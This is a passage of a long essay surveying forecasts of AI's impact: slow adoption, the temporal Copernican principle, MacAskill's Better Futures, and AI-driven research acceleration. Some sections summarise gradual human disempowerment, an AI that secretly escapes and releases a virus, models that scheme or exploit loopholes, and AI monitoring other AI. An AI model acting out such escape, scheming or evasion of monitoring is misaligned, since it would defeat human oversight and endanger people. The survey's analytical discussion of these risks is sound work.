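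Narayanan and Kapoor are confident about safety because they think owners can control an AI system without trusting its goals. Owners can restrict what it has access to, audit it before release and monitor it afterwards. Narayanan adds that it would be dystopian for AI to own and run companies, even if its goals were good, and that people should refuse to allow it. He and Kapoor call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction". Some of the limits they expect on AI's power therefore depend on people's choices, and their forecast will fail if enough people choose differently.

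### What Narayanan and Kapoor have revised

Since the original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor have kept the four steps but withdrawn one claim and qualified another. The withdrawn claim was that a cognitive bias explains why AI seems to be spreading so fast. By September 2025 they had decided that the impression had a real cause. People who took up the internet in the 1990s had years to get used to the idea while prices fell and they tried it at work or at a friend's house. A new AI capability can reach hundreds of millions of people almost at once, and they must keep deciding whether to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor think losing that waiting period has probably made adoption slightly faster, and has made it feel dramatically faster.

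The qualification concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. The 2025 guide argued that its thesis would hold even then, because so many of the limits lie outside the technology, but admitted in a footnote that the thesis was more likely to be wrong in that case. In July 2026, Narayanan made the exception part of the thesis, saying that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. He still doubts that any event in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. But the AI Futures Project expects recursive self-improvement to happen, so the exception covers much of the disagreement.

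Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, clarify that the first essay's argument about slow adoption applies to jobs and the economy. Slow adoption doesn't protect against misuse, because someone who wants to attack a power grid does not have to reorganise a company first. For misuse, they rely on resilience, meaning many separate defences throughout society, and they complain that governments have been reluctant to pay for it. Slow adoption could even make matters worse, since the hospitals and utilities that need better defences are among the institutions that adjust slowly.

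Narayanan and Kapoor warn against taking a position midway between their view and that of *AI 2027*. The two views rest on incompatible accounts of how technology changes society, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be entirely wrong than slightly wrong. Someone who cannot decide between the two accounts should therefore have a bimodal forecast, like the forecaster who was torn between two theories of growth.

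### How far adoption has got

The two camps also disagree about how fast AI is spreading now. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody has shown it to be spreading faster than earlier technologies once intensity of use is taken into account. One study found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, two years after the first mass-market product. That was twice the share who had personal computers three years after the first mass-market PC. But the same study estimated that AI was used in only 0.5–3.5% of working hours, and a computer cost far more than a chatbot account.

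A popular chart shows that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, far sooner than Instagram, Spotify or Netflix did. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor object that these are poor comparisons. A social network like Instagram is of little use until other people have joined, Spotify was initially invitation-only, and Netflix charged for a subscription. Many of ChatGPT's first users were also people who try any app that others are talking about. A year later, ChatGPT had apparently grown to only 200 million users.

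Two months is also too short for people to change how they work, which is where the delay should occur under the four-step account. Widespread use that takes up few working hours fits that account, but it also fits the early stage of a rapid rise, so figures from 2024 can't show how long the later steps will take.

### The temporal Copernican principle

Another argument for expecting ordinary times does not depend on data about AI. The Copernican principle in cosmology holds that humans do not observe the universe from a privileged place. In *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, Freddie deBoer (2024) says he thinks we should assume that we do not live at a privileged time either. Modern humans have existed for about 250,000 years. If they last another 50,000, a life of 100 years covers about 0.033% of the total (deBoer mistakenly gives 0.33%). He argues that we would need extraordinary evidence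 to believe that the most important period in human history falls within our lifetimes.

DeBoer's principle, that people should presume they are not living through an important period, is more sceptical than anything in Narayanan and Kapoor. If AI reorganises work over the next few decades as thoroughly as electricity did, those decades will be an important period.

He also conflates the claim that our lifetime contains the most important period with the claim that it contains a particularly important one. A century picked at random from the 3,000 in his count has a 0.033% chance of being the most important, but if ten of them were particularly important, it would have a 0.33% chance of being one of those.

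The blogger Scott Alexander, whom deBoer had criticized by name, replied in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* (2024). He first argues that the closest humanity has come to destroying itself was probably a false nuclear alarm in the Soviet Union in 1983, and that the biggest climate shock is under way now. If each century were equally likely to contain such events, it would be a strange coincidence for both to fall in deBoer's lifetime. The climate example is weaker than it looks because, as Alexander admits, a larger warming took place 130,000 years ago, though over several thousand years. The nuclear example is better, because nobody could start a nuclear war by accident before there were nuclear weapons.

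Alexander then asks what kind of event we are trying to predict. Asteroid strikes don't depend on human activity, so they are equally likely in every year, and 0.03% is the right figure for the largest strike in human history. The greatest playwright in history could be anyone, so the chance that they are alive today is about 7%, the share of all people ever born who are alive now. Alexander thinks inventions depend instead on technical and economic progress, much of which is recent.

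World output rose from about $40 trillion a year to about $120 trillion during deBoer's lifetime, so two thirds of all growth in dollars has happened since he was born. Alexander uses logarithms instead, because measuring in dollars would give a small improvement to a modern tractor more weight than the invention of farming. Logarithms give equal weight to equal percentage increases. On this scale, a rise from 10 to 100 bushels of corn counts as much as a rise from 1,000 to 10,000. He also tries total factor productivity, the part of growth that does not come from using more labour or equipment.

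| How one divides up history | Share within one present-day lifetime |
|---|---|
| Years | 0.03% |
| People ever born | 7% |
| Growth in world output, in dollars | 66% |
| Growth in world output, in logarithms | about 20% |
| Growth in productivity, in absolute terms | about 35% |
| Growth in productivity, in logarithms | about 15% |

From these, Alexander settles on a 15% chance that the greatest technological advance so far happened during deBoer's lifetime. The economist Robin Hanson defines the singularity as a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since there have been two such changes, Alexander doubles the figure to about 30% for the singularity.

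### How well the 15% and the 30% hold up

The logarithmic figure depends on the starting date. If one tripling of output is a fifth of all the growth in history, then output has tripled five times and is now 243 times larger than at the start, which implies a starting economy of about $500 billion a year. If one starts instead with the first farmers, and assumes four million people who each produced $1,000 worth of goods a year, output has grown 30,000-fold and deBoer's lifetime contains only about 11% of the growth. Alexander presents his numbers as rough guesses and expects different definitions of a lifetime to change them by a factor of two or three.

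Doubling 15% to 30% is close to the correct arithmetic, but it gives the wrong probability. If two independent events each have a 15% chance of falling within a lifetime, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.85² = 28%. This is the chance that at least one of the two past revolutions happened in a given lifetime, for someone who does not know when they happened, but we know that neither happened in ours.

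To forecast a third revolution, one has to assume that revolutions arrive at a constant rate per unit of proportional growth. There have been two so far, so if the next lifetime brings another 15% of the growth to date, we should expect 0.3 revolutions in it and a 26% chance of at least one (1 − e^(−0.3)). This is close to Alexander's answer, but it requires a stronger assumption than the one he states. Two events are also too few to estimate the rate precisely, and a standard 95% confidence interval for it puts the chance anywhere between 4% and 66%.

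Alexander is less sure about the end of the world. If it came tomorrow, about 7% of all the people who had ever lived would have been alive to see it. He tentatively offers 7% as the chance of an apocalypse in our lifetime, but points out that the one doesn't follow from the other. Humanity might last for millions of years and include trillions of people, in which case very few of them will witness the end.

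### DeBoer's rejoinder and the hinge of history

DeBoer argues in *To Learn to Live in a Mundane Universe* that ordinary times are by definition more common than extraordinary ones, and that people tend to exaggerate the importance of their own. He adds that by Alexander's reasoning, someone in the 1810s, 1860s or 1910s had as much reason to feel special as we do.

People in the 1810s did think they were living in an important period, and they were right, because the industrial revolution was under way. DeBoer himself considers the inventions of roughly 1830 to 1970 far more important than the iPhone. His examples suggest that important periods come in clusters and that people can sometimes tell when they are living in one.

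DeBoer's better argument, for which he relies on the economist Robert Gordon, is that progress has slowed since 1970. Plumbing, electricity, cars and antibiotics transformed America between 1910 and 1960, but a person from 1960 would have recognised most of what was in a home in 2010. American infant mortality fell from about 15% to 2.6% over the first period, and to 0.6% over the second. DeBoer asks why we should assume that progress will now speed up. Alexander's productivity figures allow for some slowing and still give 15%, but they describe the last lifetime. If growth keeps slowing, the next lifetime will contain less of it, and a revolution will be less likely.

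The philosopher William MacAskill has developed a more careful version of deBoer's argument. *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* (2022) examines Derek Parfit's remark that we live during the hinge of history, its most dangerous and decisive period. MacAskill makes the claim precise by asking whether an altruist can do more good by using resources now than by saving them for later. He recognises that the answer might be yes if humanity is about to lock in its values or is passing through a dangerous period that it will leave behind if it survives.

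MacAskill gives two arguments against the claim. First, it is extremely unlikely before one looks at the evidence, and the evidence is not strong enough to overcome that. Second, people's ability to influence the future has grown as they have learned more, so we should expect later generations to have more of that ability than we do.

The 7% in Alexander's reply is the share of all people born so far who are alive today, and it falls if we also count people not yet born. If another 100 trillion people are still to come, the eight billion alive today are about 0.008% of the total. A long future therefore makes it look less likely that we are at the hinge, though it also makes the hinge more important.

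One could also count from the moment when humanity first became able to destroy itself. Suppose each century after that has a 10% chance of settling humanity's future if no earlier century has done so. The first century then has a 10% chance of being the decisive one, the second 9% and the third about 8%. Counted this way, an early century is the best single guess even if the future is vast. The rules of probability don't determine which way of counting is correct. Choosing one requires a view about what makes a century decisive, which is the matter in dispute.

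Strong enough evidence can overcome even a very low starting probability. To raise deBoer's 0.033% to an even chance, we would need evidence about 3,000 times more likely if he were wrong than if he were right. Starting from 7%, the evidence would need to be only about 13 times more likely, and from 30%, little more than twice as likely. People meet evidence as strong as 3,000 to 1 all the time. Alexander gives the example of a baby who can see the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward. Few babies are born in Los Angeles, but this one should be nearly certain of being there.

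The equivalent for AI is harder to identify. Evidence favouring one side would have to concern the later steps, such as institutions adjusting in two or three years instead of decades. Rising test scores are not enough, because Narayanan and Kapoor also expect capabilities to rise quickly.

### Whether the fastest adopters set the pace

The AI Futures Project expects such evidence to appear soon, and thinks Narayanan and Kapoor have been studying the wrong adopters. The original essay draws on tools that predict which defendants will reoffend or which patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hospitals and courts mostly use simple, decades-old statistical methods. They have good reason to be cautious, since one widely sold sepsis tool missed two thirds of cases.

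The AI Futures Project argues that these examples reflect the 2010s, when an institution had to buy a specialised system and train its staff. A doctor can now open a chatbot without asking anyone. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, and another in which adoption among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in one year. It also points to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an update. xAI briefly withdrew it, and millions of people went back to asking it questions afterwards. The AI Futures Project concludes that the boldest users will set the pace of adoption.

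Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such surveys count anyone who has tried AI, whatever they tried it for. In the American Medical Association's survey, most doctors used AI, but many used it for tasks such as typing up dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11% the year before. The two sets of figures are less contradictory than they appear, because individuals may be taking up AI quickly in ways their employers never record, while the institutions change very little.

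The importance of slow adoption depends on who has to adopt AI. For AI to double national income, most of the economy would have to adjust, including its slowest parts. The AI Futures Project's scenario requires only the AI companies, the government and the armed forces to adopt it. AI companies know the technology best and face few regulations in using it themselves, so what slows adoption in hospitals may not slow it there. Once a company had superintelligence, the group argues, the system could help remove the remaining obstacles, for example by persuading officials to loosen regulations. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that better design of an AI system can overcome obstacles outside it. Whether AI could become that capable through its own research is a separate dispute.

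The two sides also disagree about how much experience AI needs. Self-driving cars took two decades to develop, but a teenager learns to drive in a few months. The AI Futures Project infers that the cars took so long because they learned inefficiently from data, and sees no reason why future AI should learn less efficiently than a person. This argument answers the claim that learning from the world must be slow, but it is weaker against the point about clinical trials, where the delay comes from waiting to see what happens to patients.

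Other critics accept the slow timetable but reject the label "normal technology." *AI is not normal technology*, a post on LessWrong, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but argues that this would not make AI continuous with past technologies. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the possibility of machines with humanlike minds. People would then have to decide whether such machines were conscious and whether to give them legal rights, questions that did not arise with electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor could concede this without giving up their account of how fast AI will spread, but they would find it harder to keep describing AI as a tool.

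### Losing control slowly

The most troubling objection to the ordinary-technology view applies even if change is slow. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could permanently lose control of their future through a long series of small steps, without a sudden jump in capability or an AI that plots to seize power.

They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do the work more cheaply, those who run these institutions have less reason to care what people want. Something similar already happens in countries that depend on oil revenue, where the government can more easily ignore its citizens because it does not depend on taxing them.

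Each step could make sense for whoever takes it. A firm that insists on human managers may lose customers to one with faster and cheaper AI. As more firms automate, wealth shifts towards the owners of AI, who can spend it on lobbying for laws that favour further automation. AI-made news and entertainment might also change what voters think about automation. People could still hold elections and own shares long after these stopped giving them much influence. If they could never recover that influence, Kulveit and colleagues would count the result as an existential catastrophe.

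One reply is that people have remained useful through earlier waves of automation. Narayanan points out that cash machines made it cheaper to open bank branches, so banks opened more of them and employed more tellers. The number of radiologists has grown since the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton predicted a decade ago that they would be practically extinct within five years. Translators have kept their jobs although AI translation was close to human quality nearly ten years ago. In all these cases, however, people still did part of the work, so the cases are weak evidence about what would happen if AI could do all of it.

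Narayanan and Kapoor would also say that if the change takes decades, governments will have time to decide which powers AI should never have. This is the best reply available, and the extra time is a real advantage of a slow transition. But Narayanan sees the same drift in his own profession. He warns researchers that they will gradually give up control if they treat agents as black boxes, and that they will lose what little skill they have if they use AI for tasks they have not mastered. He recommends self-discipline, but that tends to put researchers at a disadvantage when they compete. He and Kapoor also observe that rivalry in law and scientific research is so strong that people use gains from AI to outdo each other, with little benefit to society.

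People cannot do without electricity, yet they still decide how to generate it and what it should cost, so dependence on AI would not by itself put AI in charge. For the loss of control to be permanent, the institutions that AI ran would also have to resist correction, perhaps by the methods of lock-in that Finnveden and colleagues describe. Kulveit and colleagues offer a plausible way for people to lose their bargaining power, but it is less clear that people could never win it back. The danger would be more credible if governments began to raise most of their revenue from AI companies and very little from taxes on wages.

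## The case for a transformed world of middling value

People could keep control of AI, use it to end poverty and disease, and still fail to achieve most of what they could have. MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays from the research organisation Forethought, argues that this is the likely result if humanity avoids catastrophe. Fin Moorhouse co-wrote the two essays that contain most of the argument.

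MacAskill puts humanity's chance of surviving this century above 80%, counting a permanent AI takeover as a failure to survive. If humanity survives, he expects the future to be 5–10% as good as it could be. He put this figure below 1% in an earlier book, but raised it after considering how people might steer towards better outcomes.

If the chance of survival is 80% and surviving futures are worth 10% as much as the best future, removing every threat to survival would add 0.2 × 10% = 2% of the best future's value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 0.8 × 90% = 72%. MacAskill still thinks the two tasks deserve roughly similar priority, because improving the far future may be much harder than preventing a disaster.

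### A scale from extinction to the best future

MacAskill and Moorhouse give extinction a value of 0 and the "best feasible future" a value of 1. The best feasible future is one at the 99.99th percentile, meaning humanity has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing better. They call a future "near-best" if it is worth at least 0.9, and "mostly great" if it is worth at least 0.5.

They place other futures on the scale by comparing them with gambles. A future is worth 0.1 if it is exactly as good as a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. They set aside moral views that do not allow such comparisons.

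A future can score low without its people being miserable. In a 2026 question-and-answer session, *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse conceded that the scale can make futures sound barren when they are not. A world worth a hundred-thousandth of the best could still be far better than ours, with real joy and freedom. It would be "middling" compared with what was possible, but an extreme improvement on the present.

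### How a wonderful world could fall short

MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people who live as they like, on Earth or beyond it, with no wars and very little animal suffering. Such a world could have lost most of its potential value without anyone in it noticing, even though many people would consider it close to perfect.

For example, its citizens might treat digital minds as property and leave them much worse off than they could have been. If they gave digital minds the vote instead, the minds might soon outnumber people and take over most decisions, which would be a disaster if human values are specially important. MacAskill and Moorhouse do not say which policy is right. They think there is often no safe choice that every reasonable moral view would accept.

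People with different theories of well-being also disagree more about what to aim for as technology improves. Today, someone who thinks that only pleasant experiences matter and someone who also values knowledge and friendship will both want people to have health, money and education. But a civilisation that could design new minds might create beings in constant bliss who know nothing and have no friends. The first person might think this ideal, while the second might think it almost worthless.

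Societies can make enormous moral mistakes without realising it. Slavery and the subjugation of women often did not seem obviously wrong to people at the time, and MacAskill and Moorhouse blame prevailing moral beliefs for them, not a shortage of resources. Today, farmers keep tens of billions of animals in miserable conditions. These examples are good evidence that at least one serious mistake could survive in a rich society. They are weaker evidence about how many would survive, since wealth might end some, for example by making animal-free meat cheaper than farmed meat.

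### Multiplying and adding

How much a few mistakes matter depends on how the parts of a good future combine. Suppose there are five parts, such as happiness, freedom, variety, the treatment of digital minds and the share of available resources that people use well. A society scores 0.8 out of 1 on each. If its value is the product of the scores, it is worth

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33,

so it has lost two thirds of the possible value. If its value is the average of the scores, it is worth 0.8 and has lost only a fifth.

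One very low score makes a bigger difference. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a future that scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The average is 0.78, but the product is 0.021.

They also consider futures whose value is the product of five independent scores, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Their value averages about 0.03, and a future better than 99.9% of the others is worth only 0.48. About one future in 1,300 is worth more than 0.5, whereas half would be if value were the average of the five scores.

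These results depend heavily on the scores being independent. If all five scores were instead always equal, because a society's wisdom determined how well it did on every issue, their product would average 0.17 and exceed 0.5 in about 13% of futures. The scores are probably partly correlated. A society that reasons well about digital minds may also reason well about population, but it can care about freedom without knowing how many people there should be.

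The multiplicative model fits moral views on which the value of one good thing depends on whether others are present. Someone might think that happiness is worth little without freedom, or that a world of happy, free but identical people has lost most of its value. The additive model fits the view that knowledge, beauty and friendship each make the world better even without the others.

Total utilitarianism, which judges a world by the sum of everyone's well-being, has both features. The total equals the number of people multiplied by their average well-being, so a civilisation that reaches 80% of the maximum on each has 64% of the maximum value. But the total is also a sum over places. If half the galaxies contain ideal societies and the other half contain nothing of value, the universe has half the maximum value. A mistake that everyone makes therefore loses much more value than a mistake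 confined to one region, which is a reason to want different societies to try different things.

### Whether value levels off

The answer also depends on whether more resources always make a future proportionally better, a view that MacAskill and Moorhouse call "linear". About 20 billion galaxies are within humanity's eventual reach, so on a linear view an ideal civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of the possible value. To come close to the best possible future, a civilisation would also have to use the resources of all those galaxies in almost exactly the best way. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that the best uses are far better than nearly all others, much as a few cities are far larger than the rest.

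On a "bounded" view, value levels off towards a maximum. If the maximum is low enough, a comfortable future is already close to the best possible. For example, suppose *x* star systems full of good lives have a total value of *x*/(*x* + 0.25). One such system is worth 0.8, and no number of systems is worth more than 1.

There are two ways to deal with bad things on such a view. One can subtract the bad from the good and then apply the formula, or apply the formula to each separately and then subtract. The choice makes little difference to a small civilisation and an enormous difference to a large one:

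| Future | Linear | Bounded, good and bad combined first | Bounded, good and bad kept separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One comfortable star system, a thousandth of it bad | 10⁻²² | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| An ideal Milky Way and nothing elsewhere | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All 10²² reachable stars, 100 of them bad | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that a mostly great future is hard to reach on nearly all plausible moral views. If a view counts good and bad separately, a civilisation spread among the stars has to eliminate almost everything bad. If it combines them first, a tiny change in the balance between vast amounts of good and bad can move a future from no better than extinction to near-best, which seems absurd. Putting a bound on the value of the whole universe does not help either, because the universe is so large that humanity can change its total value only slightly,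 and value is almost linear over such a small range.

However, the first row of the table is a problem for their conclusion. On both bounded views, a comfortable civilisation that never leaves its own star system does well. Counting good and bad separately makes success difficult only for a civilisation that expands, so someone who holds this view could reasonably prefer that civilisation stay in its own star system.

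On a linear view, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge this consequence. It is absurd, which is a good reason to take bounded views seriously despite their own faults.

The choice between the two can reverse practical decisions. Suppose the best future is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0. A cautious policy gives a 5% chance of the best future, a 90% chance of a common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction. An ambitious policy gives a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a dystopia worth −1. The ambitious policy is worth 0.6 however good the common-sense utopia is, while the cautious policy is worth 0.77 if that utopia is worth 0.8 but only about 0.05 if it is worth 0.0001. MacAskill and Moorhouse find that people who are unsure which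 moral view is right can get either answer, depending on how they convert one view's units of value into another's.

### How people might reach a narrow target

A narrow target is not always hard to hit, because people can aim for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, but aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. People might aim for the best future in the same way.

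They would first have to agree on what it is. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that present agreement will last, because much of it concerns things like health and wealth, which are useful for almost any purpose. Superintelligent advisers could correct factual mistakes and bad reasoning, but people who start from different values might still reach different conclusions. Others might not want to follow the advice. If there are objective moral truths, they may be so strange that people will not want to act on them. If there are none, there is little reason to expect everyone's values to converge exactly.

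Wealth could make people more generous, since a person can only use so much for themselves. The evidence so far is not very encouraging. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world's billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year from their wealth and that they give away about $50 billion, or 6%. Their giving is a much larger share of their spending, perhaps 20–50%, because they reinvest most of their income.

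MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in trade between people with different values. If most people wanted a common-sense utopia and a few were total utilitarians, the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies. Both groups would get almost everything they wanted. The deal works because the majority's view is bounded. Two groups with different linear views would both want every galaxy, and each would lose about half of what it cared about if it gave up half of them.

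Bargaining also gives people an opportunity to make threats. Someone who does not care about animals could threaten to torture them unless animal lovers paid. If people spent 1% of all resources on carrying out such threats, and good and bad counted equally, the future would lose about two percentage points of its value. If bad counted a hundred times as much as good, the future would be worse than extinction. Trade could also fail because a small group held all the power or because a majority banned what a minority valued most, and lock-in could make either failure last.

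MacAskill's 5–10% is an average over all these possibilities, so a typical surviving future need not be worth 5–10% of the best. A 7% chance of a near-perfect future and a 93% chance of one worth almost nothing by comparison would give about the same average. On linear views, this split fits the argument better than a typical value of 5–10%, because a civilisation that misses the target usually misses it by a lot. The forecast is then bimodal on MacAskill's scale, even though most of the low-scoring worlds might seem wonderful to us.

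### Criticism of *Better Futures*

A review on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, objects that scores between 0 and 1 leave out futures worse than extinction, such as one in which people spread suffering wild animals across the universe. This is a fault in the model, and negative scores would not fix it, because the product of two negative scores is positive. Responding to a similar complaint, Moorhouse said that he and MacAskill left such futures out to keep the argument focused, and that they do not consider them very unlikely.

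The omission could change the conclusion. If futures without extinction were otherwise worth 10% as much as the best future on average, a one-in-ten chance of a future as bad as the best one is good would bring the average slightly below zero. Extinction would then be no worse than survival on average, and preventing the worst futures might matter more than pursuing the best.

The reviewer also argues that MacAskill should be far more pessimistic, because if value is the product of hundreds of factors, an average future might be worth only 10⁻²⁰ of a near-best one. But adding factors also lowers the value of the best future humanity could realistically hope for. With 100 independent factors, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the average product is about 8 × 10⁻³¹. The 99.99th percentile, which is MacAskill's definition of the best feasible future, is about 8 × 10⁻³⁰, so the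 average is about a tenth of that. The average is this high only because a few extremely lucky futures pull it up, so the example mostly shows that we can learn little about real probabilities from the toy model.

Another criticism is that nobody knows what the world will be like after AI overtakes people, so nobody can tell which actions today would improve it. For example, the reviewer says a space treaty that governments sign now might be worse than one they could write later with a superintelligence's help. MacAskill agrees that the difficulty of making a difference is the best argument against giving this work priority. The criticism applies more to his advice than to his forecast, since people could fall far short of the best future whether or not anyone today can prevent it.

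In the discussion thread, a commenter named Rafael accepted that the best futures are a narrow target, but asked why anyone should aim for a target that humanity will probably miss. He compared society to a ship that its crew could keep improving, so that it reliably moved into better waters. Moorhouse answered that aiming for great futures is a rule of thumb, and that he would not support a reckless plan such as giving one group all the power and hoping for the best. He hopes that aiming for great futures and steadily improving society will mostly lead to the same actions. Both approaches give reasons to avoid concentrating power.

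They could still conflict. Rafael pointed to the political philosopher Gerald Gaus, who warned that the nearest improvement sometimes lies in the opposite direction from the ideal. For example, a permanent ban on digital minds would prevent their mistreatment but also rule out any future in which they lived very good lives.

### Five worlds of AI

The computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak sort AI futures differently in *Five Worlds of AI* (2023). They first ask whether progress in AI will soon run out of steam, which would lead to a world they call AI-Fizzle. If it does not, they ask whether civilisation will continue in a recognisable form, and whether the result will be good or bad:

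| | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|
| Civilisation recognisably continues | Futurama | AI-Dystopia |
| Civilisation changes beyond recognition | Singularia | Paperclipalypse |

In Futurama, AI changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. It does many experts' jobs at a fraction of the cost, but remains a tool, and most people feel no more inferior to it than to a car that can outrun them. AI-Dystopia has similar technology, but governments and companies use it for surveillance while a small elite grows rich. In Singularia, AI systems improve themselves and treat humans as benevolent gods would. In Paperclipalypse, similarly powerful systems wipe humanity out.

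Futurama and AI-Dystopia are intermediate in how far they depart from the present, but not necessarily in value, since life under an AI-powered dictatorship could be terrible. Aaronson and Barak recognise that the same world could seem like Futurama to one person and AI-Dystopia to another, just as people now disagree about whether modern technology has done more to relieve poverty or to entrench inequality.

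MacAskill and Moorhouse would add that even Singularia might be worth only a tiny fraction of the best future if the benevolent AI served a small population and left the other galaxies empty. A forecaster could therefore give Singularia high odds and still agree with MacAskill. The two schemes measure different things, so an outcome forecast as "good" in one is not necessarily good in the other.

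### Barak on how AI might go wrong

Barak, who works at Harvard and OpenAI, returned to the bad outcomes in July 2026 with *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*. He thinks AI will more likely than not turn out very well. If it goes badly, his best guess is a "hot mess", in which many lesser problems combine, rather than a single cause such as a cyberattack, a dictator or a rebellious AI.

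In one example, job losses turn the public against AI, and companies build fewer data centres. Computing power grows scarce, so they reserve it for their richest customers. Terrorists then use AI in an attack, and the American government restricts new models to laboratories and the security services. China starts a secret programme of its own. One side eventually believes it has a temporary military advantage and is tempted to strike first.

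None of the early steps in this story is a catastrophe. Barak compares it with the First World War, which none of the countries involved intended to become a four-year global conflict. The story therefore counts against assuming that moderate shocks lead to moderate results. But it depends on every step happening, so it illustrates how events might combine without giving any reason to think they will.

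Barak finds stories of a sudden AI takeover less likely. Yudkowsky and Soares tell one in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where an AI called Sable secretly escapes, releases a virus and gains control of the physical resources it needs. Barak considers *AI 2027* much more realistic, because its AI systems become dangerous over several generations rather than through one abrupt jump in ability. He still thinks that scenario is unlikely, though he can't rule it out, and he expects to see warning signs first.

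Barak's main reason is that current models show what he calls "bounded misalignment". When a model fails at a task, it usually misunderstands the request, exploits a loophole or ignores an obvious limit because it is too focused on finishing. It does not pretend to do the task while secretly pursuing an unrelated goal. If this remains true, developers can use one AI system, even a more capable one, to monitor another without worrying that the two will conspire. He does not think the models are simply too weak to scheme, since an OpenAI model recently refuted an 80-year-old geometry conjecture, and the summary of its reasoning alone took up 125 pages.

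A model that schemed well enough would look the same as one that did not scheme. Barak accepts that this is hard to test, and recommends monitoring models throughout training to catch scheming before they become good at hiding it. He does not define bounded misalignment precisely or claim that it will last. His argument gives reason to expect some warning, but only if developers watch for it and act on what they find.

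He is also less confident about AI systems that help to build their successors. He thinks misalignment will almost certainly grow or shrink as the systems improve, because it would take a remarkable coincidence to keep it constant. He is optimistic that developers can make it shrink. Even if it grew, it could settle at a tolerable level before causing a disaster. But if each generation of AI passed on slightly larger faults to the next, minor errors could eventually lead to a very bad outcome, and faster research would leave people less time to notice.

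## Whether AI research done by AI would keep accelerating

In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that outdid people at every intellectual task, including designing machines. It could design a better successor, which could design a still better one, and Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". If one happened, the slow steps that Narayanan and Kapoor describe would have to hold back a technology far more capable than today's.

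Some writers define an intelligence explosion more strictly than others. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use the term for AI compressing years of advances into months or less. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reserve it for capabilities that reach infinity in a finite time. They mostly study a weaker condition, self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps getting faster even if the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stay the same. They dispute Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" happen, since progress could slow down even with AI doing all of the research if new ideas were hard enough to find.

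Economic growth has jumped before. Robin Hanson estimates that the world economy doubled roughly every 900 years once people farmed and every 15 years or so once they had industry, 60 times as fast. Another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to three months. But in Hanson's account, growth settled at a new steady rate after each jump, so the jumps are precedents for a much faster economy, not for one that accelerates without end. They are also little evidence about whether AI would cause another jump, which depends on how much progress a given amount of research produces.

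### A growth equation for research

Economists often describe technological progress with the equation

growth rate of *A* = *θ* × *R*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*).

Here *A* is the level of AI technology (for example, how much work a system can get out of one chip), *R* is research effort and *θ* is a constant. The exponent *λ* measures how much extra progress comes from extra research effort. It is usually below 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If *λ* is 0.5, a company needs four times as many researchers to double its pace.

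The exponent *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already made and cannot make again: removing duplicated text from web data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from.

Until recently, *R* grew because companies hired people and bought chips. If AI did the research, *R* would grow with *A*, since a system that needs half the computing power can run as twice as many copies on the same chips. If *R* rises in proportion to *A*, the growth rate becomes a constant times *A*^(*λ* − *β*). Progress then speeds up if *λ* is greater than *β* and slows down if it is smaller. Suppose that the first doubling of *A* takes a year:

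| | *λ* − *β* = 0.2 | *λ* − *β* = 0 | *λ* − *β* = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the one before | 87% | 100% | 115% |
| Time for ten doublings | 5.8 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| Length of the eleventh doubling | 3 months | 1 year | 4 years |

If the left-hand case continued forever, infinitely many doublings would occur in less than eight years. That is physically impossible, so the equation must stop applying at some point. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) therefore includes the distance to the limits of software in its model, along with the initial speed-up from automation and the returns to research.

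In the right-hand case, progress slows with every doubling, yet AI technology still improves about a thousandfold in 20 years. AI could therefore change drastically within a working lifetime even without an intelligence explosion.

### Estimates of the return to research

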